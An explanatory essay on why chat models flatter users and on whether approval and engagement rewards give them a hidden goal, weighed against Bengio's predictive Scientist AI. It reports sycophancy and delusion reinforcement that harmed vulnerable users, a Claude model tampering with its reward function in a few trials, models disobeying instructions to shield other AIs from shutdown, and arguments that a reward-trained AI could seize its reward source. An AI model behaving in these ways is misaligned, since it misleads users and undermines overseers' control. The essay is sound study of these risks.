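# Approval and engagement rewards as a source of hidden goals in chat models, and what they imply for AI trained only to predict

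## How a chat model is trained and where user approval enters

A chat model is a language model that a company has trained to reply to people's messages in conversation. Many current products add tools, such as web search or code execution, but a plain chat model has none and can affect the world only through text that somebody reads. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made chat models familiar, and by late 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users.

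Chat models have contributed to serious harm through their replies alone, although discussions of dangerous AI usually concern systems that can act on their own, for instance by breaking into computers or moving money. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Eight US states are now suing OpenAI, partly over how the chatbot responds to vulnerable people, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. These cases raise the question of what makes a system dangerous when it can only write.

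Physicians in San Francisco (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with a history of depression and anxiety but not psychosis. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. Badly short of sleep after being on call, she began asking GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother.

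It is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed to this. The woman took prescription stimulants, had barely slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. She relapsed three months later, largely without encouragement from the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues still judge from the chat logs that the chatbot's replies helped her first delusions form.

Those replies are examples of delusion reinforcement, in which a chatbot repeatedly confirms a user's false and fixed beliefs over a conversation. It is related to sycophancy but more extreme. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. Some definitions also assume that the model has a goal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, describes a sycophantic model as one that will "single-mindedly pursue" human approval. The narrower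 definition covers only the replies and leaves open whether the model has a goal. Whether it does depends a good deal on how companies make these models.

### From raw text to a released product

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment at each point in an enormous collection of ordinary text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next word a higher probability. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The model continues text in the same style, whether it is a recipe or a quarrel, but has no settled habit of answering questions.

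Nobody rates the model's answers during pretraining, so approval signals (measures of whether people like an answer) and engagement signals (measures of use, such as conversation length or whether a user returns the next day) play no direct part. The model can still learn flattery from the text, because people flatter one another in writing. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, raises a broader concern with Richardson and other colleagues in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives.

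Everything after this point is post-training, the work of turning a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order, in which the company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but the text now consists of good answers to requests.

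Approval can enter here through the choice of examples. An author may favor warm answers, and an existing model may pass on habits from its own training on approval. The selection can also be deliberate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each of many real user messages, Meta generates several candidate replies, scores them, and keeps the best one as an example to imitate if its score is high enough. Part of the score comes from two predictors trained on user behavior, one estimating whether the user will write again within ten minutes and the other whether the user will give a thumbs-up. Even a model trained only to imitate these examples therefore learns from replies that Meta picked partly for their expected effect on users.

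Next comes the reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers. In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and converts the gap between the two numbers into a predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a rater will prefer each one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices raters made.

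The reward model's score is a forecast of human preference, so approval is built into it. If raters are told to prefer accurate answers, the score will track accuracy as far as they can judge it. At Meta, Nie and colleagues instead had raters rank replies by how engaging they were, and the resulting score was the main reward for the chat model. That score reflects paid raters' opinions about engagement, which may differ from what users do.

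A reward model can also learn from users directly, without comparisons. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji. Users give hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, meaning that users keep coming back. When the proportion of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher.

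Developers then use the reward model for reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Unlike imitation, this stage provides only a score, with no example answer to copy, so it reinforces whatever raises the score, including tricks that nobody intended. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits how much the reward can change the chat model.

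Most companies combine several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each reward strongly affects how the model behaves. Han and colleagues held helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and trained versions with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7 percent more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28 percent more, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. Under strong pressure to earn hearts, the model also began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

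Candidate models are tested before release. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experts try the model by hand, checks safety, and then runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. The company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta's tests lasted seven days and measured how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight models it deployed after launch raised both measures, by as much as 8.8 and 19.4 percent. An A/B test doesn't change a model's weights, but it influences which model the public gets. Conversations with the released model then supply data for the next version. Meta went through 15 versions in this way.

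### Reward for approval, reward for engagement, and choice by results

The phrase "training for engagement" covers at least three practices, though accounts of sycophancy often treat them as one. Evidence for one does not necessarily apply to another.

Approval enters training most directly as a reward. When a rater prefers a reply, or a user gives it a heart or a thumbs-up, reinforcement learning makes similar replies more common. Meta did this in its heart experiment. OpenAI did something similar when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

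Engagement is harder to use as a training reward, because whether someone returns tomorrow depends on many things besides the wording of one reply. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are difficult to model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash, addressed this problem. The team trained a network to predict user behaviors after each reply, including appreciation, agreement, new insight and a return within days. They combined 26 of these predictions into one score and trained the chatbot to favor high-scoring replies. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who came back the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who came back after a week rose by 2.60.

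Zhu and colleagues' simulations are more relevant to sycophancy. A score based only on predicted user returns produced about half the retention gain of the full mixture, while a score based only on the likelihood that the user would agree with the chatbot produced about 95 percent of it. Both figures rely on simulated users and a second model's forecasts of retention, and Zhu and colleagues trust the ranking of the scores more than the sizes of the gaps. The ranking still suggests that approval may be the easiest thing to optimize for a company that wants people to return. Zhu and colleagues regard the agreement-only result as a failure that their mixture is meant to prevent. At Meta, Nie and colleagues kept predictions of user behavior out of reinforcement learning because they had noticed that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model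 could earn reward by flattering.

An engagement score can also steer a chatbot without training it. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, was an early example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on signs of interest, such as whether the user kept writing or asked for a different reply. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Retention rose by more than 30 percent. The chat model's weights never changed, so any pull toward engagement came from the selection of replies.

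A company can also use engagement to decide which version to release. It trains several versions, perhaps with no engagement reward, and releases the one that users return to most. This is selection by deployment results. OpenAI chose the April 2025 update partly in this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test preferred that version and were more likely to come back to it daily, and that the company released it although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies that it measures success by time spent or clicks, but says it does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Approval can be a release criterion too. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart predictor, alongside other checks, to screen out versions that users would like less.

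Picking one version out of eight provides at most three bits of information about what users like, whereas the reinforcement learning run in the heart experiment made on the order of 10,000 updates. A single choice among a few candidates can hardly produce an elaborate strategy for keeping people talking, but it can easily favor the most flattering candidate, and these choices add up over many releases. A company's models could therefore drift toward flattery even if it removed every thumbs-up from its training data.

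### What a text-only system needs in order to be dangerous

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim that an AI system needs three properties to pose the dangers they describe, chiefly a loss of human control. Each property is a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the means a system has to act on the world. Goal-directedness is a tendency to favor some outcomes over others and to adapt one's behavior to bring them about. They claim that removing any one of these properties would prevent most of the dangers.

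A chat model plainly has some intelligence. It can also have considerable affordances, or means of acting, though they look negligible. The same paper points out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can act through the people who talk to it, and a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users. The dispute is therefore mostly about goal-directedness. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model that has learned only the distribution of human text has no goals of its own, and it typically acquires them in post-training, through instruction tuning and human feedback. Their 2026 paper calls the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behavior that designers never specified, and notes that human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. This suggests that chatbots have a hidden goal of being liked and getting users to return.

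The harm alone does not establish such an aim. The woman in San Francisco had asked the chatbot for "magical realism energy", and a text predictor, a model trained only to continue human writing, might have produced similar replies because mystical prompts tend to be followed by mystical replies. The claim that danger requires all three properties is about loss of control, so it does not rule out a system with no goals hurting someone by agreeing with them at the wrong moment.

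Bengio proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would learn to estimate the probability that statements are true and would not be rewarded for the effects of its answers. It would treat human writing as evidence to explain, recording that someone made a claim without adopting the claim or the motives behind it.

Whether chatbot sycophancy supports that proposal depends on two questions. Does reward for approval or engagement cause the sycophancy, or would a model trained on human text flatter people anyway? And if reward is the cause, would a system trained without it avoid the problem if its makers still chose which version to release by how well people liked it?

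## Four readings of sycophancy and what each concludes about predictive AI

Researchers who agree that chatbots flatter people disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about an AI trained only to predict. Bengio's best-known explanation is that rewarding a model for approval gives it a hidden goal. Others think imitating human writing is enough to produce flattery, flattery is a habit with no goal behind it, or companies are measuring the wrong thing. The explanations overlap, and Bengio holds versions of two of them.

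### Reward creates a hidden goal

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use simple systems to show what counts as goal-directed. A chess program prefers winning to losing, so it qualifies. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities does not, because its outputs simply follow from the data. If a developer makes one category count twice as much as another, however, the classifier has a preference. Applied to sycophancy, their argument runs as follows:

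1. A model trained only to match human text has no preference among outcomes in the world.
2. Instruction tuning (training on example answers to requests) and human feedback then turn it into an assistant, and the feedback rewards answers for their effects on the people who judge them.
3. Rewarding those effects favors answers that steer people, including in ways that no designer asked for.
4. Chatbots flatter users although their makers say they do not want this, which is what an unspecified goal of pleasing people would produce.
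5. A predictor trained without reward for its effects would have no such goal.

The step from rewarding an effect to creating a goal needs the most defense. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can happen. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when they use raters' approval as a measure of good advice. Or a system may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In a well-known video game experiment, researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which normally lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. Training a chat model is similarly ambiguous because accurate answers usually please raters. A model could score well whether its goal was accuracy or pleasing people, since the two goals lead to different answers only when the truth is unwelcome.

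Bengio has been blunter in interviews. He told the World Economic Forum that the trouble comes from AI systems having goals "that we did not put in". *'It is sycophantic, it's going to lie,' said AI godfather Yoshua Bengio* (Panda, 2025) reports his complaint on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that chatbots gave him only positive feedback until he lied to them. "If it knows it's me, it wants to please me," he said, and he called sycophancy "a real example of misalignment". The story suggests that a chatbot's feedback can depend on who seems to be asking. An approval-seeking system would behave that way, but people also criticize work more gently when speaking to the person who did it, so a model that merely imitated people might do the same.

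In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues use an analogy to explain why a wish to please could cause problems beyond bad advice. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a grown grizzly can take the fish from the trainer. Similarly, they argue, a capable AI trained on reward might seize control of whatever supplies the reward, and would then have reason to stop people from switching it off. If they are right, flattery in a weak system could be an early sign of a goal that becomes dangerous in a strong one.

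If this explanation is right, base models should flatter little, and sycophancy should grow with the amount of training on approval. A model with a goal of being liked should also adapt to the user, praising one who enjoys praise but offering a little criticism to one who distrusts it. Strong sycophancy before any reward training would be evidence against the claim that training on approval causes it. If sycophancy appeared only in response to a few fixed cues, that would be evidence against calling it a goal.

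The remedy is to train a system without rewarding it for its effects. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, that he once showed a room of specialists a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." He likes to compare the alternative to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people react to it foolishly. A predictor trained this way would have no incentive to tell people what they want to hear.

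### Imitation is enough

The case for blaming imitation has five steps:

1. A text predictor continues a passage as a human author probably would.
2. People often flatter one another. They praise friends' poems, agree with employers and soften bad news.
3. A message that shows off a poem or states a firm opinion resembles the start of such an exchange.
4. A flattering reply is therefore often the most probable one, even if nobody has ever rated it.
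5. Taking reward out of training would leave this flattery in place.

Better prediction would not solve the problem. Suppose seven in ten replies to proud amateur poets in the training text praise the poem, whatever its quality. A perfectly calibrated text predictor would then praise bad poems seven times in ten. Bengio and colleagues themselves make the general point that a model trained on text learns whether someone would say a thing, which is different from whether it is true. Instructing the model to make only true statements would not guarantee that it does, because people given that instruction still lie and make mistakes, and their writing is in the training data too.

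The main support for this view comes from research on the stages of training. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argues that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because three open models were typically already sycophantic before it began. But by then the models had learned from example answers as well as ordinary text, and such examples can be skewed toward what wins approval, as Meta's were. Zehr's result is therefore stronger evidence against blaming preference training than it is evidence that human writing is enough to cause sycophancy. The evidence on base models is disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that a later test by the writer nostalgebraist did not reproduce the finding on OpenAI's base models.

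The amount of flattery is a problem for the simplest version of the imitation argument. The same paper describes a comparison in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than people did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48 percent of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A faithful imitator of average human replies should not exceed the human rate by so much. A model might if it imitated a narrower group, such as customer service staff, and training on example answers could push it that way. Defenders of the argument therefore need to say whom the model is imitating.

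They should also expect flattery to vary with the kind of writing a prompt resembles, and to fall when developers remove flattering exchanges from the training text. If base models showed almost no sycophancy and it then rose steadily with approval training, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

If the argument holds, training a model only to predict text does not prevent sycophancy. Scientist AI might still avoid it, but only if it does not actually imitate the people whose writing it learns from.

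### How Bengio blames both reward and imitation

Bengio's papers trace misaligned agency to both reward and imitation. The 2025 paper makes the first argument in one section and the second in the next. It says that a pretrained language model is not goal-directed, but also warns that a model trained on human text would absorb "the full range of human goals", including self-preservation.

The idea of a persona resolves much of this conflict. According to Bengio and colleagues, a text predictor learns to imitate many kinds of people, and the prompt tends to evoke one of them. The network as a whole may have no preferences about outcomes even when the character it is imitating has goals. For example, it will write a persuasive second half to a swindler's letter, and it will just as readily finish the victim's complaint to the police. It has no preference about who ends up with the money, but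 the swindler's letter could still deceive someone.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that human feedback amplifies a problem that begins with imitation, and that together the two favor outputs that steer people. On this reading, the model acquires human drives through imitation, and reward strengthens the ones that win raters' approval.

When 80,000 Hours asked Bengio why he put so much weight on pretraining, he cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain by reward because it is unclear how it would help the model. Protecting others like oneself, however, is a familiar human trait. He concluded that pretraining is "still a big part of these hidden goals". This reasoning is hard to apply to flattery, because it is obvious how flattery could earn reward.

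The 2025 definition is in some tension with Bengio's 2026 interview. Under the definition, a text predictor that flatters people exactly as often as human writers do has no preference of its own. In the interview, Bengio says that pretraining a model to predict text induces implicit goals. The earlier definition depends on whether training favors an outcome, while the later usage seems to cover any output that looks like the pursuit of one. If goals are defined in the later sense, removing reward cannot be enough to prevent them.

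Bengio's Scientist AI has a separate safeguard for each source of the problem. The system would explain human writing instead of imitating it, and the effects of its answers would not be used in training, so approval could not shape those answers. The abstract of Bengio's talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* combines the two aims, proposing AI that tries to understand the world "rather than trying to imitate or please us".

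Evidence of flattery in base models would therefore undermine a plan that only removed reward, but strengthen the case for the safeguard against imitation. It would also count against adapting existing models, a shortcut that Bengio is considering. Wiblin (2026) explains in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* that Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, plans to do this as well as train small models from scratch. Bengio acknowledges that his mathematical guarantees would not cover the adapted models. Those models would start with whatever they had already absorbed from human text and human raters.

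### A habit with no aim behind it

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, challenged the link between reward and goals in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The first two steps below come from that essay, which is about reinforcement learning in general. The remaining steps extend its argument to chatbots.

1. Reward changes a network's weights so that the computations behind a rewarded output become more likely in similar situations.
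2. Nothing in this process automatically makes the network value reward.
3. When a flattering reply earned reward, the network was processing the user's message and a fitting response, so the reward strengthened that processing.
4. Sycophancy is therefore a trained tendency to agree and praise, and it requires no goal of being liked.
5. It says little about whether AI systems will pursue goals, or whether a predictor would avoid doing so.

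Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so the button strengthens its trash-collecting behavior. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because the decisions that training strengthened were never based on getting the button pressed. The grizzly bear analogy leads to the opposite conclusion. To make the disagreement precise, Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

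Turner argues that training does not necessarily favor systems that seek reward just because it selects systems that get a lot of it. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that try to maximize it. Selection also favors anything that correlates with reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, so selection does not single out reward as what a system learns to value.

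Bengio and colleagues rely on a mathematical result showing that, under mild assumptions, taking over the reward mechanism is the policy that earns the most long-term reward. Turner responds to arguments of this kind that theorems showing reinforcement learning finds the best policy apply only under certain conditions, and that a real system that met them by trying every action would quickly destroy itself. Both claims could be true, since taking over the reward mechanism might be the best policy in theory even if practical training never came near it. The disagreement is about how close very capable systems would get to that policy.

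Turner has since partly qualified the 2022 argument, which assumed that a network early in training has no concept of reward to act on. Language models do have one, because they have read about reward. In a 2025 note on the essay, Turner concedes that reinforcement learning from human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". In a later reply, Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer. Turner would consider this prediction wrong if researchers published a case in which a system, after standard training, chose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Turner also writes in the reply that Bengio is wrong to treat reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers by definition.

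Both sides cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. Bengio and colleagues treat the study as evidence that leading models are capable of weak forms of reward tampering in contrived scenarios. Turner emphasizes that the model rewrote the function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The low rate supports Turner's view of what training usually produces, but the eight cases show that tampering is possible.

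Turner's argument has a large gap when applied to sycophancy, though, because it concerns a goal of getting reward, whereas the suspected goal of chatbots is to be liked. Turner expects a robot rewarded for collecting trash to end up steering toward clean rooms in a wide range of situations. By the same logic, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing people could end up steering toward pleased people. A comment on Turner's later reply, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, suggests drawing the chain of causes and asking which point on it the system's motivation targets. For a chat model, the chain runs from the reply to the person's reaction, then to the score, then to the change in weights. Turner argues against a goal aimed at the score. A goal of being liked would be aimed at the reaction, and a mere habit would involve only the reply. To conclude that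 sycophancy has no aim, one would need evidence that training strengthened only ways of replying.

Some findings do suggest that sycophancy is a habit. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, earlier researchers found that models flatter more when users make statements than when they ask questions, and more when users sound certain or write in the first person. Rephrasing a statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. A habit triggered by wording would produce this pattern, but so might a goal of being liked, because a neutral question reveals less about what the user hopes to hear. A better test would be to block a model's usual forms of praise and see whether it finds new ones, especially when pleasing the user makes it worse at its assigned task. If it did, the habit explanation would look much weaker.

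*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a reply to Turner's essay, contends that the thesis fails even for the training algorithms Turner had in mind, because of meta-learning, in which a trained network comes to run a learning process of its own. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) proposes that sycophancy and the harmful behavior of AI agents are two strategies of a single system, which complies in normal conditions and becomes hostile to people when its existence is threatened. If so, a model's sycophancy would reveal a lot about how it behaves as an agent, and training that reduced either behavior would probably affect the other.

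If flattery is only a habit, it neither supports nor undermines Scientist AI. Bengio would have to argue for it from other evidence, such as experiments on deception and self-preservation.

### The fault lies in what companies measure and sell

It may not matter what goes on inside the model if companies are improving it against a bad measure. This argument has the following steps:

1. Companies train and choose models by measures such as raters' preferences, thumbs-up ratings and daily return.
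2. Those measures favor agreement even when it does the user no good.
3. Any system that a company improves against such a measure will tend to become more agreeable, whether or not it has goals.
4. Measures that put accuracy or the user's longer-term interests first would remove the pressure, even if companies kept using reinforcement learning.
5. A predictor trained without reward would still drift toward flattery if its maker chose versions by engagement.

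In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it, which may explain why people's ratings mislead. Suppose an entrepreneur wants her business to survive and gives encouraging replies high ratings because she believes encouragement keeps her going. A model trained on those ratings learns to encourage her even when she needs to hear that the business is failing.

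In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) trace the problem to biased preference data and derive a correction to the training. They start with the model that ordinary training on human feedback would produce and find the smallest change that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. They measure the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a base model agrees with false claims 20 percent of the time and ordinary training would raise this to 35 percent, the correction would hold it at 20 percent. This prevents the sycophancy that reward would add but leaves any that the model learned by imitation, so it would fully solve the problem only if base models were hardly sycophantic.

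*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) also keeps reinforcement learning. It draws on the Bayesian truth serum, a survey research technique that gives high scores to answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. This is meant to reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers. Based on a similar diagnosis, Slingshot AI mixed many predictions into the reward for its chatbot Ash.

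Bengio and colleagues doubt that better measures will be enough. A complete specification of unacceptable behavior might have to list exponentially many cases, and a more capable system would be better at finding the ones left out. Raters told to punish flattery will catch only the flattery they notice, so the company might end up with a model that flatters more subtly. This is a strong objection to relying on a slightly better reward to control a very capable system, but a weaker one to the claim that today's chatbots would flatter less if companies stopped rewarding them for it.

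If the measure is the problem, similar models trained and selected on different measures should differ substantially in sycophancy, and the difference should persist with new users and topics. Sycophancy that remained after every reasonable change of measure would suggest a deeper cause.

This argument also challenges the idea that a predictor is safe because of how it learns, since developers can select a model by its results in deployment even if its training used no reward. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this, and their requirements for Scientist AI forbid developers to choose among versions based on what happens after deployment. But developers must follow that rule themselves, because nothing in the network can enforce it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that competition leads companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The same pressure could tempt a company selling Scientist AI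 to break the rule, perhaps by releasing the version that customers found most reassuring.

### Where the four explanations part

The explanations give different answers to three questions.

| Explanation | Where does sycophancy come from? | Is it a goal? | Can it return without reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Reward for effects on raters and users | Yes, though nobody specified it | No, if training and selection ignore the effects of answers |
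| Imitation | Flattery in human writing | Not necessarily, though the people imitated may have one | Yes, in any model that imitates people |
| Habit | Replies that training strengthened | No | Yes, as another habit |
| Bad measures | What companies measure and sell | The answer makes little difference | Yes, if companies choose versions by approval or engagement |

The source of sycophancy is the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can compare a model before and after each stage of training. They may well find that both imitation and reward contribute. Suppose a base model endorses users' false claims 30 percent of the time, and 50 percent of the time after training on approval. Imitation would be enough to explain the first 30 points, and reward would have added 20. Researchers could not tell from those figures alone whether any of the flattery serves a goal.

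Whether a sycophantic model has a goal of being liked or only a habit of agreeing matters most for predictions about stronger systems. A habit of agreeing can harm people, but there is no particular reason for it to grow into manipulation. A system with a goal of being liked could use each new ability to pursue that goal, for instance by remembering what moved a user last month.

People disagree over whether sycophancy can return without reward partly because they use the word "reward" differently. Turner's essay uses it to mean a signal that changes a network's weights, which excludes choosing finished models by popularity, while Bengio's rule covers both the signal and the choice.

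## How optimizing for approval produces agreement and manipulation

Reward can make a chat model more sycophantic only if the people who give it prefer agreement at least sometimes. Paid raters slightly prefer agreement, and ordinary users prefer it too. Training can turn a slight preference into a large change in a model's behavior.

### What raters and users prefer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early search for this preference in training data, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset where raters had picked the more helpful response in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each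 feature shifts a rater's choice when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response a rater preferred. The effect was still small, as no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses, but when an answer could not be both truthful and agreeable, they sometimes chose the agreeable one.

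Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user met a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. These models are long obsolete. Sharma and colleagues did not test versions of the same assistants trained without human feedback, so the results could not show what caused the behavior.

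In a further experiment that came closer to a cause, Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the reward model scored. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates gave more truthful answers with the request than without it. The reward model could therefore distinguish more truthful candidates, but without the request it had scored some of them below less truthful ones.

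Users may be easier to please than paid raters, because the conversation is often about them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice on personal matters, where sycophancy usually means taking the user's side. They found that 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

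Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticize their conduct. The table shows by how many points the endorsing replies changed participants' ratings.

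| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, participants rated the endorsing chatbot's replies about 9 percent higher and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it. They also trusted it more. When Cheng and colleagues had people write to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement. People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends, so a company that trained a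 model on these ratings would reward it for this harm.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared the supportive chatbot with one that disapproved. They had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer support to criticism, but not that they prefer flattery to tactful neutrality. Participants also only stated an intention to return after a single exchange, and they may not act on it.

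Asking users to reward honesty might not help much. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so a user who upvotes a flattering reply may believe it was accurate. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI didn't help either. They trusted the reply less, but it changed their judgment of the dispute just as much.

### How training amplifies a small preference

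*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, shows mathematically when even a preference of only a few percentage points matters.

Their analysis starts with the reward model. The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two answers' scores into a predicted preference. It also works in reverse, so the gap can be calculated as the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55 percent of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. That is close to the largest effects Sharma and colleagues found. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

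Reinforcement learning next shifts the chat model toward answers with higher scores. In the idealized case where training finds the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so a small β means that the reward counts for more. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so a value of 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.)

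Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30 percent of the time and corrects it 70 percent of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the weight on agreeing by exp(0.2), about 1.22. The weights are then 36.6 for agreeing and 70 for correcting, so the model agrees 34 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is exp(2), about 7.4, and the model agrees 76 percent of the time.

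| β | Factor applied to agreeing answers | Agreement, if it starts at 30% | Agreement, if it starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 39% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 54% | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 76% | 13% |

The raters' preference is 55 to 45 in every row. Even with raters almost evenly split, a model can end up agreeing with a false belief three times in four, because training shifts it toward the higher-scoring answer as far as the penalty allows, even when the difference in score is small.

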